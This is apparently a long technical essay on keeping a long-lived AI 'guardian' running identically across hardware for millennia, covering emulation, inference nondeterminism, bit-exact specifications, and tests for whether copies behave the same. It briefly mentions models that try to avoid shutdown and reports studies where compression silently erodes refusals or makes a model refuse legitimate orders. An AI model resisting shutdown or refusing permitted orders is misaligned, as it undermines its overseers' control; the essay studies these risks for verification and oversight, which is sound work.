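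Chifir is much too small to run a guardian, and it would also be too slow. Its 8 megabytes of memory would hold about one part in 240,000 of the weights. A network with a trillion weights needs about a trillion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to produce one word. If the machine needed 50 instructions for each multiplication and addition, and carried out 200 million instructions a second, one word would take almost three days. Operators could still use such a machine as a reference, checking samples of a fast implementation's work against it.

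Rosenthal rejected the approach in *Long Tien Nguyen & Alan Kay's "Cuneiform" System* (2016). He argued that all the costs come at the start and that nobody can foresee the problems of the next thousand years, so archivists should concentrate on the next few decades and then repeat the exercise with better technology. The objection about costs applies to archives with a lot to save and little money, which is not the guardian's situation. The objection about foresight seems right, but a guardian's operators can keep a one-page machine in the archive and still do continuous maintenance.

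### Stacking emulators

After the first move to new hardware, the guardian's original code runs on an emulator. At the second move, the operators can either run that emulator inside another one or write a new emulator of the original machine.

Stacking means making the third machine imitate the second, which goes on imitating the first. This makes each replacement less work, since the operators no longer have to understand the first machine. But each layer slows the guardian down. If every emulator makes programs ten times slower, five layers make them 100,000 times slower. Even if each layer made programs only 1% slower, 2,000 layers would slow the guardian by a factor of about 440 million. A mistake in any layer would also remain under every layer added later.

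The alternative is to retarget the emulator, which means writing a new one for each machine, directly from the description of the original machine. Only one layer of emulation is ever needed, and a mistake in one emulator does not pass to the next. Checking every copy of the weights against the master copy follows the same principle. The drawback of retargeting is that people must still understand the original description in year 9,000.

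Nguyen and Kay's scheme has two layers, no matter how many times the software moves to new hardware. Engineers write an emulator of the original computer once, run it on the simple machine, and rebuild only the simple machine for each move. If each rebuild takes an hour, as it took Sitaker, 2,000 moves over ten millennia would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year. Testing each version and making it fast would take far longer.

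### What happened to real programs

The BBC's Domesday Project is often cited as a warning. It recorded life in Britain for the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, an eleventh-century survey of England, and the BBC published it in 1986 on two supposedly almost indestructible video discs. Within about 15 years, hardly anyone had equipment that could play the discs, though they had not decayed. According to Ariadne's *Domesday Redux*, the software ran on a virtual machine so that it would work on two makes of computer. But the virtual machine still needed a special disc player that manufacturers had stopped making.

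Several teams then rescued the project, but some of the rescues failed too. doc.surf's *BBC Domesday Project* describes how a programmer, Adrian Pearce, reconstructed one of the discs for ordinary PCs and put it on the Web in 2004. His version went offline in early 2008 when he died suddenly. The BBC ran another version from 2011 to 2018. Today the Centre for Computing History's *The BBC Domesday System* offers three of the disc sides in a browser-based emulator, while the original Domesday Book is still readable after more than 900 years.

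IBM's mainframes are the best example of successful software preservation. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different speeds that all ran the same programs. IBM specified what each instruction did separately from the circuits of any one model, and its later mainframes have kept to that description while adding to it. Many application programs from the 1960s can still run unchanged on current machines. The System/360 family could also emulate the older IBM 7090 and 7094 to run their programs, which CLIR lists among the evidence that emulation works. This compatibility lasted mainly because customers who depended on old programs kept paying for it. However, IBM did change some of the arithmetic in the late 1960s, altering machines already in use to keep an extra digit in some calculations because the original design had lost accuracy.

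Preserving a program by rewriting it can lose features without people noticing, as happened with the early chatbot ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in the 1960s for an IBM 7094. In 1966 he published an account of how it worked, but not its code. Other people wrote their own versions, first in Lisp and later in BASIC, and these spread so widely that many assumed the original was in Lisp. In 2021 researchers found a nearly complete printout of the original in Weizenbaum's papers. They filled in the missing parts, ran the program on an emulated 7094 with a restored version of MIT's operating system, and published the result in January 2025 as *ELIZA Reanimated*. The original let users edit its script of responses during a conversation, which most of the rewrites had left out. Without the original code to compare them with, hardly anyone could have noticed the difference for over fifty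 years.

The closest thing to a success rate comes from scientific programs. In 2019 Nicolas Rougier and Konrad Hinsen challenged researchers to rerun their own code from papers at least ten years old. According to *Nature*, 35 people proposed to reproduce 43 papers, and 28 of these attempts, or 65%, led to a report. This rate is probably too high for code in general, since the entrants volunteered and knew their own programs. But some may have dropped out for lack of time rather than because the code failed. Those who finished often had to track down old tools or repair the code first.

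### Does a frozen program rot?

Robin Hanson uses software as a main example of his general argument about decay. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes how engineers keep modifying a large program to suit new tools, tasks and conditions. Its parts become increasingly dependent on one another, so each change is harder to make without breaking something. Eventually starting again costs less, and a new program replaces the old one.

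Sitaker names a number of programs from the 1970s that were still in use about 40 years later, but notes that in many cases little of the original code remained. Maintainers had kept the names and purposes of these programs while replacing most of their code.

A frozen program avoids this kind of decay. Donald Knuth, for example, stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has since only corrected errors. He also published a demanding test that any new implementation must pass before its makers may call it TeX, and he avoided floating point when calculating line and page breaks so that they would fall in the same places on every machine. People still use TeX widely more than 35 years later, but they usually run it with newer programs that handle modern fonts and file formats.

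A frozen program usually fails because it no longer fits its surroundings. The Domesday discs needed a player that no longer existed, and old scientific code often needs an old version of some library. An unchanged program also becomes less secure as attackers learn more about it. Rosenthal cites research finding that the time between discoveries of new weaknesses in a released program shortened as the program aged. An archive can protect an old program by disconnecting it from the network, but a guardian needs its connections to do its job.

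The makers could put separate programs, called adapters, between the frozen guardian and the outside world. When a new radar replaces an old one, engineers would write an adapter that converts its signals into the old format and the guardian's commands into the new one. Emulator developers already do something similar when they replace the software that controls an obsolete device with new software for a simulated one. The rot Hanson describes would then mostly affect the adapters, which the operators could rewrite without changing the weights.

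These changes can still do harm. A guardian that receives distorted measurements can make a bad decision even if its own programs are perfect, and its replicas may all receive the same distorted measurements if they share an adapter. Operators should test each new adapter by running the old and new sensors side by side for a while and comparing what reaches the guardian, which means installing the new sensor while the old one still works.

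### What AI developers keep

AI companies retire models after a few years or less. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Its reasons included the models' possible welfare and the safety risk from models that try to avoid being shut down.

To run a model, an engineer needs its weights, its architecture (the arrangement of layers the weights belong to), the inference code, and the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces and gives each one a number. If someone lost the tokenizer's table and rebuilt it with every number off by one, the model would receive the wrong piece of text every time, even if its weights were perfectly preserved. The public commitment mentions only the weights, not these other parts, the hardware, or the documentation. The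 essay *Model weight preservation* assumes that the commitment includes the architecture and inference code, which seems likely because the weights would be of little use without them.

Keeping the hardware as well would be much more expensive. For the same essay, three language models estimated that storing Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost under $100 a year and that keeping all the hardware that runs it would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. These are rough guesses, but a difference that large explains why a company would promise to keep the files and not the machines.

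Developers that publish a model's weights usually publish its tokenizer and architecture too, so many copies exist outside the company. If the company closes, people can still run the model as long as the shared software libraries and GPU drivers it relies on keep working. A model whose weights were never published might be lost when its developer closes.

*Model weight preservation* quotes Olle Häggström's objection that keeping a model's weights would be reckless if the model turned out to have extremely dangerous abilities, because somebody could steal them. A guardian's operators would face a similar risk with every backup, especially if the backup included everything needed to run the guardian.

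### How far the evidence reaches

The first stored-program computer ran in 1948, so people have 78 years of experience preserving software, less than one hundredth of the guardian's 10,000 years. IBM's line of compatible computers has lasted 62 years. The successes are also the cases people remember. ELIZA could be restored because someone had kept a printout, but nobody knows how many programs from its time were lost.

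More importantly, the rescuers could usually still ask people who remembered the originals. Jeff Shrager, a member of the ELIZA team, had written the popular BASIC version in the 1970s. The programmers who rebuilt Chifir from a page could read its English and already knew what a jump instruction was.

A guardian's makers could test the instructions in its archive before anyone needs them. For a programming contest in 2006, the organisers gave teams a description of an imaginary 14-instruction machine and a long program that ran only on it. Teams that built the machine correctly found a small operating system inside the program. The makers could set a similar challenge using the guardian's archive, for people who had never worked on the guardian and couldn't consult its makers. Their successors could repeat the test every generation and rewrite any instructions that people had begun to misunderstand,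 keeping the originals for comparison.

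## Specifying a neural network so that another machine can run it exactly

The instructions for rebuilding the guardian's computer have to define its arithmetic completely, including the order in which it adds numbers, because rounding can make the result depend on that order.

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even ones from there to 512. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds such ties to the neighbour whose eighth significant binary digit is 0, which here is 256. The order of additions can therefore change the result, since (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

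Suppose a unit near the end of the network adds 256, 1, 1 and −256. A machine that adds from left to right gets 0, while one that adds the two 1s first gets 2. The next step multiplies this result by a weight of 0.01 and adds it to the score of a possible next word, "Queens", which is otherwise 11.99. The rival word "New" scores 12.00. "Queens" therefore scores 11.99 on the first machine, which writes "New", and 12.01 on the second, which writes "Queens". A language model reads its own output before choosing each further word, so the two machines then continue from different texts.

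Real differences are usually smaller than this, because most processors add in a 32-bit format and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. But if a sum falls very close to halfway between two bfloat16 values, a tiny difference decides which one the machine stores, and the stored value can change by nearly 1%.

### When one machine gives 80 different answers

Even a single installation can give different outputs for the same input. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. The temperature was zero, so the program always took the highest-scoring token instead of choosing at random. The model still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,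 New York" and eight as "New York City".

A server can return different results for the same request because the number of requests it processes together, known as the batch size, depends on how many other people are using it. Many people blamed the GPU's thousands of parallel circuits, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time.

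*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can change the result of a calculation. Suppose a GPU has two processing cores and must add four numbers a, b, c and d for one request. To keep both cores busy, it gives each core half of the sum and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each core to take whole requests, and the same four numbers are added as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but they may round differently.

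The remedy is to make the order of addition independent of the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Three operations in a typical language model need changing:

1. One step rescales each token's list of numbers by their average size. A single core now handles each list from start to finish, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
2. Matrix multiplication normally uses different block sizes for different batches. The new version uses one set of block sizes for all of them, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.
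3. Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens. The program first puts the new tokens' data into the same store as the old, so that the layout doesn't depend on how many tokens arrived together. It then cuts the store into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A store of 1,000 entries becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

With these changes all 1,000 texts were identical.

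Widely used inference programs have since added similar modes, but some still have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of two of these programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one of the two models tested, every configuration sometimes gave different bits. In 90 comparisons, neither vLLM configuration ever gave the same bits when reading a text in chunks as when reading it all at once. In three of the four configurations, generating a text token by token gave the same bits as reading that text all at once in only 3 or 5 of 384 comparisons. A guardian replica that restarts by rereading its records might therefore not end up in the same state as one that never stopped.

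Deterministic execution was still expensive in 2026, as these measurements show:

| Measurement | Ordinary | Deterministic | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers on one GPU | 26 seconds | 42 seconds (55 before tuning) | 1.6 times |
| Zhao and colleagues: one token for each of 32 requests, batch-invariant | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds | 4.6 times |
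| Zhao and colleagues: the same, with batches padded to a fixed size | 19.4 milliseconds | 32.6 milliseconds | 1.7 times |

On a shared server, a few requests for deterministic answers can slow down service for everyone. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

A guardian's operators control its workload, so they can avoid most of this variation by always running batches of the same size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary inference programs give exactly the same output on every run if the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stay the same. Two A100 cards rented from different companies produced outputs that matched bit for bit. The exceptions were a few models with integer weights,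 where one routine added the cores' results in whatever order they finished.

### Moving to another machine

Thinking Machines Lab noted that its results could still differ on another GPU or with another version of the software. Later measurements show that they usually differ.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, always taking the highest-scoring token. In bfloat16, the share of problems that produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs ranged from 31% to 100% across tests, with a median of about 85%. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) found differences even between two GPUs of the same architecture running the same batch-invariant server. About 58% of calls gave different tokens, though the accuracy of the answers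 hardly changed.

The software used to run a model also affects its results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested one model on school mathematics problems under six inference programs, using the same type of GPU and temperature zero. Accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 84.8%, though five of the programs were within about 1.2 points of each other. Cankaya found that upgrading NVIDIA's software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

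More precise arithmetic makes these changes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the model's top two words had scores within 0.1 of each other, which makes the leading word at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Changing the GPU typically shifted this gap by 0.06 in bfloat16. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduced the shift by a factor of over a thousand, and at most 0.51% of problems in any test then produced different texts. But the number of gaps small enough to be reversed falls only in proportion to the size of the shift, so each tenfold gain in precision makes changed words about ten times rarer. By their figures, 32-bit arithmetic would change roughly one word in 700,000, or about one word a week for a guardian that wrote one word a second.

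Fixing the order of addition works better. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix routines that avoid the GPU's special matrix circuits and use only its basic multiply-and-add instruction, whose result the international standard IEEE 754 defines to the last bit. The order of each sum depends only on the size of the matrices. The routines gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs in every case they tested. In the full tests, only one problem still produced different texts, because of a single tied word. They traced the difference to the attention step, whose routines still varied between GPUs.

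Another difference in the tests came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight gave the model different inputs. In one case, this caused up to 37.6% of the problems to appear to diverge between GPUs.

### What the manuals leave out

The basic instructions of a GPU follow a published standard, but most of a network's arithmetic takes place in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA's documentation, quoted in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), lists the tensor cores' order of addition and rounding as "unspecified". An engineer with the weights, the source code and every manual would therefore not know exactly what the original machine computed.

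Researchers have had to work out the rules by experiment. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes tests showing that a tensor core cuts off the extra digits when it aligns a very small number with much larger ones in a sum. When the small number was one and a half times the smallest step that the circuit keeps, the result was one step. Rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to the even one, would have given two. When the number was minus half a step, the result was zero, whereas always rounding down would have given minus one step.

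The A100 adds eight products to a running total by lining up all nine numbers with the largest, cutting off everything outside a 26-bit window, and adding what remains as whole numbers. In a decimal version with a four-digit window, 1,000 + 0.7 + 0.7 comes to 1,000, because each 0.7 becomes 0 before the addition. Other GPU generations use different windows, which is one reason their results differ.

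Cankaya used such findings to imitate the GPUs in software that runs entirely on ordinary processors, so that outsiders could check what an AI company had computed. A guardian's operators would need the same ability. The program reproduced one type of network block bit for bit for four GPU models. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate values at a length of 4,000 tokens. A run through all 36 layers of a model with four billion weights also worked.

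The hardest parts to reproduce were often outside the matrix units. GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with built-in circuits, whose approximations can differ slightly from the correctly rounded result. Cankaya recorded their actual outputs, which for the exponential meant trying every possible 32-bit input and saving the results in a 4-gigabyte table. The compiler also merged a multiplication and an addition from different parts of the source code into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

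This is good evidence that one kind of computer can reproduce another's rounding exactly. The method needs a working original to test, though, and a matrix unit, unlike an exponential function, has too many possible inputs to try them all. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) compared models of the circuits with real GPUs on random inputs and concluded that the earlier models needed refinement. A guardian's makers should therefore do this testing while they have plenty of the original machines, or avoid undocumented circuits.

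### Why an exact copy is always possible

A frozen network has a finite number of weights, each with a finite number of digits. It receives a finite list of token numbers and carries out a finite number of operations. If rules fix the result of each operation and the order of operations, each input has exactly one correct output. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can compute that output, even without floating-point circuits.

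The new machine needs only whole-number arithmetic. A typical bfloat16 value is a whole number from 128 to 255 times a power of two. For example, 256 is 128 × 2¹, and 1 is 128 × 2⁻⁷. To add 256 and 1, the machine first writes both as multiples of 2⁻⁷, which gives 32,768 and 128, and adds these to get 32,896. This is over 255, so the machine divides it by 256, which gives 128.5, and raises the exponent from −7 to 1 to compensate. Ties round to the even number, so the result is 128 × 2¹, or 256, the same as on the original hardware. To multiply two values, the machine multiplies the whole numbers, adds the exponents and rounds.

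Running "the same network on different hardware" can therefore be defined precisely as producing the same output bits for every input. Physical differences between the machines don't matter as long as both follow the rules. This argument fails if the original had no fixed rule, as with the routine that added results in whatever order they arrived. The original's makers would then have to choose one order and declare it correct. Following the rules also doesn't guarantee speed, and a guardian could fail by reaching the right decision too late.

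### What the specification must contain

Cankaya lists what someone today would need to reproduce a GPU's output: the GPU model, the weights in the format actually used, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. That works while people can still look up what "A100" and "CUDA 12.8" mean. A reference specification for a guardian has to replace these names with the rules themselves:

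- the arrangement of the layers, and the weights in the exact format in which the guardian uses them, with the order of their bits and bytes;
- the number format at every step, including each point where the program rounds a value to store it, and the treatment of infinities, invalid results and numbers too small for the normal format;
- the rounding rule for each operation, and which multiplications and additions round only once between them;
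- the order of every sum, including how the program divides up long inputs;
- a table or a whole-number procedure for exponentials, reciprocals, square roots and the sines and cosines that mark each token's position;
- the tokenizer, and the fixed text that the program puts around each input, with a rule for anything that changes, such as the date;
- the rule for choosing the next word, including what happens in an exact tie;
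- the random-number generator, if the guardian uses one, with its starting value and a rule for which decision uses which number;
- sample inputs with the correct values after every layer, so that engineers can find out where a new version first goes wrong.

The specification should include the weights' number format because converting the weights to another format changes them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small model's outputs agreed 88% of the time between a 16-bit and a 32-bit format, but far less often between two 16-bit formats, where the conversion had cut digits off the weights before any calculation began.

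The state of the random number generator is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues had to attach it to each request, because a request that moved within the batch would otherwise have received a different random number. A guardian that always picks the highest-scoring word would not need a generator.

The makers can either describe all the peculiarities of their GPU's arithmetic, or choose simple arithmetic first and then train and test the guardian with it. Choosing simple arithmetic seems much better, because engineers in every later century will have to implement these rules. The IEEE standard with a fixed order of addition would work, but integers would be simpler, because adding them involves no rounding and every order gives the same total. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 such products before it overflows, enough for the sums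 in most networks. The exponentials and rescaling steps would still need exact rules. Storing the weights as integers is not enough if the program converts them to floating point before adding, as it did in the only models that Cankaya found to be truly unpredictable.

### The price in speed

If the guardian's hardware can follow the specification directly, the measurements above suggest a slowdown of roughly 1.5 to 5 times. Some of this comes from a lack of tuning rather than a basic limit. Cankaya notes that the company DeepSeek says its own batch-invariant routines have minimal overhead. Qin and colleagues' program generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's invariant modes, but it was still slower than the ordinary modes.

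Imitating an unfamiliar matrix unit in software takes more computation. Cankaya puts the overhead at ten times or more, on processors that are already much slower than GPUs. With a tenfold overhead, a large server processor that managed 16 trillion ordinary operations a second would do the guardian's two trillion operations per word in a little over a second. In practice each word would probably take several seconds, because the processor would have to read 2 terabytes of weights from memory each time.

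That may be too slow in an emergency, but many processors can share the work. A matrix multiplication consists of thousands of separate sums, and different processors can work on different sums at once even when the order within each sum is fixed. A civilisation could also build a chip around the specification, and exactness might then slow the computation very little.

### Proofs about real numbers and proofs about rounded ones

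Several groups are trying to prove that neural network compilers preserve what a network computes. Many of their results are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, so they don't guarantee that an agent will run identically, bit for bit, on another machine.

In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined XLA, a compiler that speeds up neural networks by replacing parts of a calculation with equivalent ones. One part of XLA has 175 replacement rules. Their system could express 121 of these and proved 115 correct, nearly all automatically, for grids of numbers of any size and any number of dimensions. The proofs cover true-or-false values, integers and real numbers, but not rounding. For sums, the system checks that the original calculation and its replacement add the same collection of values, regardless of order.

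One rule they discuss allows a compiler to add up two lists separately and then add the two totals. This is correct for real numbers, but if the lists are (256) and (1, 1), a bfloat16 machine that added all three numbers from left to right would get 256 before the compiler applied the rule and 258 after. A compiler with a perfect proof that its rules are correct for real numbers could therefore still change the guardian's answers.

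*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) works at a lower level, verifying translations from software into the commands that make a specialised chip carry out a whole layer. It covers several translations for two chips, one for speech recognition and one for image networks. The most complicated had 28 loops on the hardware side, and the researchers used 29 rewriting steps to make the software match it. Each proof applies only to particular layer sizes. The proofs also treat the chip's special number format as a black box, so they show that both sides call the same operations in the right places, but not what those operations do to the digits. Some of the rewriting steps rely on real-number algebra, such as replacing (a + b) × c with a × c + b × c, which can change the rounding.

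*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) deals with rounding explicitly. It defines a network once in the proof assistant Lean, then can interpret that definition using real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, or intervals that bound the error. The 32-bit version can also run as a program. This approach is close to what a reference specification needs because it makes clear which numbers a theorem refers to. The proofs do not cover the GPU routines that make the network fast, and the paper labels those routines as unverified.

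Of these projects, the one by Qin and colleagues comes closest to proving that actual rounded results match. They prove that the same request gives the same bits regardless of batch size, scheduling or reuse of stored data. Their proof shows that two runs apply the same operations to the same inputs in the same order. The results must then match under any rounding rule, so the proof doesn't analyse rounding. The program also gave identical bits in all 5,488 comparisons they ran. But the proof assumes that the GPU compiler and the hardware behave as expected, and it covers only one installation at a time. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as they point out, a program that always returned zero would be deterministic too.

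A guardian's operators could use the same approach to compare the new machine's program with the reference specification. They would forbid the compiler to rearrange any sum. This would make the code slower but the proof much easier, because it would not have to cover rounding errors. They would still need an accurate model of each instruction on the new processor.

None of these projects has proved that the compiled code of a large language model matches a written specification bit for bit. Until someone does, operators can test each new machine on recorded inputs. Cankaya suggests hashing the values in the last layer at the end of a long text. Nearly all earlier calculations feed into those values, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the machine did the whole calculation correctly for that input.

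## When a reimplementation that is not bit-identical counts as the same agent

The guardian's operators may one day have to accept a copy that is not bit-identical to the original. Exact emulation might be too slow in an emergency, or the makers might have left a rounding rule out of the specification. The operators would then need a weaker standard for whether the new machine runs the same agent. They could require outputs within a numerical tolerance, the same probabilities, the same answers on a test set, the same internal mechanisms, or the same goals. These standards get looser roughly in that order, but a copy can pass a stricter one and still fail a looser one.

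### Scores and probabilities

Two networks agree within a tolerance of 0.01 if the scores they give to possible words or actions never differ by more than 0.01 on any input. Operators can test this on sample inputs. For very small networks, they can also use an automatic solver to search for an input that breaks the limit. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) covers both an exact and a tolerance-based version of this check.

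Suppose the original guardian scores "raise the alarm" at 2.004 and "wait" at 2.000. A copy that scores them at 2.000 and 2.003 is well within the tolerance, but it waits. A copy within the tolerance can reverse only close decisions, where the original's margin is 0.02 or less. The makers could therefore tell the guardian to ask a person whenever its margin is below 0.1. Two copies might still disagree about whether to ask, if one calculates a margin of 0.0999 and the other 0.1001, but that is probably less dangerous than disagreeing about whether to act.

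A tolerance on scores can also reject a harmless change. Adding 5 to every score breaks the limit but doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the program turns scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. Operators can avoid this by comparing the probabilities instead, for example with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' probabilities. If the original gives the alarm 70% and waiting 30%, and the copy gives 65% and 35%, the total variation is 5%. For a language model, operators can feed both versions the same text and compare their probabilities for the next word at every position.

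*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them. The share of positions where the most likely word changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a total variation of 1% means that roughly one top choice in a hundred has changed. Most reports on compressed models instead give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is harder to interpret because the factor that converts it into changed choices varied fourfold between models and texts.

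This rule of thumb holds for changes that push close decisions about equally in both directions, as compression did in these tests. A change that always pushed the same way could alter several times as many decisions for the same total variation. An average total variation of 0.1% could also come from either a tiny shift at every position or a complete reversal at one position in a thousand.

If an agent chooses at random, two copies with identical probabilities can still make different decisions. If each copy raises the alarm 70% of the time, using different random numbers, they will disagree in 42% of cases.

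### The same average with different answers

Developers usually check an altered model by comparing its accuracy on a test set with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this check can miss many changed answers. They tested six methods of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original's, but under every method except the gentlest, many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% in the worst case. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of change, while the change in accuracy is only their difference.

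The gains nearly matched the losses because the models were less confident in their wrong answers, so those changed more often. This made up for the fact that a changed wrong answer counts as a gain only if the new answer is right. When Dutta and colleagues compressed a model with 70 billion weights to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on a broad knowledge test changed, and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a model that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change about 53 of its wrong answers. If 40% of those became right, slightly more than the one in three expected by chance with four options, the model would gain 21 right answers. Its accuracy would fall by less than one point, even though 51 answers had switched between right and wrong.

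Answers flipped more often on harder tasks. The rate was 12 to 30% on multi-step school mathematics problems and 2 to 4% on trivia questions.

A guardian's operators should therefore count individual disagreements with the original and ignore the average score. They also need to know how often the original's own answers change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changed answers beyond those caused by restarting a model, changing its batch size or switching its inference program. If the guardian's original is deterministic, it has no such changes, and every disagreement comes from the move.

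If a copy agrees with the original on 3,000 randomly chosen past decisions, the operators can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.1% of decisions of that kind. But a guardian's most important decisions are rare. If the original intervenes in one case in a million, a broken copy that never intervenes will agree with it 99.9999% of the time. The test set therefore needs to contain many emergencies, most of which the makers will have to invent.

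### Compression and refusals

The same problem affects safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared small models' writing quality with how often they refused harmful requests, across 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality stayed the same or improved while refusals fell by at least 12 percentage points. In the worst case, a model with about one billion weights came 8 points closer to the reference answers while its refusals fell by 68 points, so anyone who checked only writing quality would have approved it.

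None of these nine cases used the 5-, 6- or 8-bit formats in the main series tested, so mild compression seems much safer, but the safe level varies between models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the stored context that a model consults while it writes, in 11 models with up to 72 billion weights. Refusals collapsed suddenly, at 6 bits in one model family and only at 2 bits in another. A standard measure of how well a model predicts text gave no warning.

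Changes in bias can also cancel out in an average. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that across all the compressed models, about 12% of answers to questions involving bisexual people flipped between biased and unbiased, but the net change was only about one point. With stronger compression, the changes can be mostly toward bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that at 3 bits, 6 to 21% of test items that had shown no bias became stereotyped.

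*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved trustworthiness. But stronger refusals are also an unwanted change in a guardian, because it may fail in its task if it refuses a legitimate order to act.

A guardian's operators have no need to compress it, and moving the same weights to new hardware should cause much smaller changes than these studies found. The studies are more useful as evidence of which tests miss which changes. They would apply directly if a future generation of chips supported only low-precision numbers and someone proposed converting the guardian to run on them.

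### Training a new network to imitate the old one

Some machines might also be unable to run the old network at a useful speed in any format. Operators could then train a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the old one, the teacher. Engineers call this distillation and often use it to make smaller models.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes how well a student model performs on new data from how closely it matches its teacher's predictions. Students often predicted very differently from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In one test, teacher and student were image classifiers with the same design. Adding synthetic images to the training data brought the student closer to the teacher but made it less accurate, so better performance is not a reliable sign of closer imitation.

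A later paper, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, even when both had the same design. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites similar findings for language models, where a student can be as accurate as its teacher without agreeing with it or keeping its patterns of reasoning.

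A student may well be a good guardian, but it is more a successor to the original than a copy of it. Its operators would also lose the simplest way to find faults, which is to compare the two networks' weights and intermediate values, because these would no longer match.

### Faults that the tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, is the best public account of running one model on several kinds of hardware while trying to keep its behaviour the same. It describes three faults that had made the company's Claude models worse during August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It has what it calls "strict equivalence standards", but their aim is the same quality of response on every platform, which is a much looser requirement than identical output.

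The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after engineers changed how they distributed traffic. The second fault was a bad setting on the TPU servers that sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer.

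The third fault was a compiler error. Engineers had noticed the previous December that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely word. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different steps could then identify different words as the most likely. In decimal, for example, one step might record the highest probability as 0.3004 while another rounded it to 0.300. If the program kept only words that reached the recorded maximum, it would discard the most likely word.

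The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. The program used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely words, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

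Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had first tried new versions on small groups of users, but these checks did not reveal the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of an answer may not change the final result. It adds that the evaluations were noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints prompted the investigation.

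Anthropic then switched to the exact method of finding the most likely words, even though it was slightly slower. It also developed better evaluations for distinguishing working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. These measures matter even more for a guardian, because it has no large group of users who would report problems. People might notice that a guardian is faulty only when it fails to prevent a disaster.

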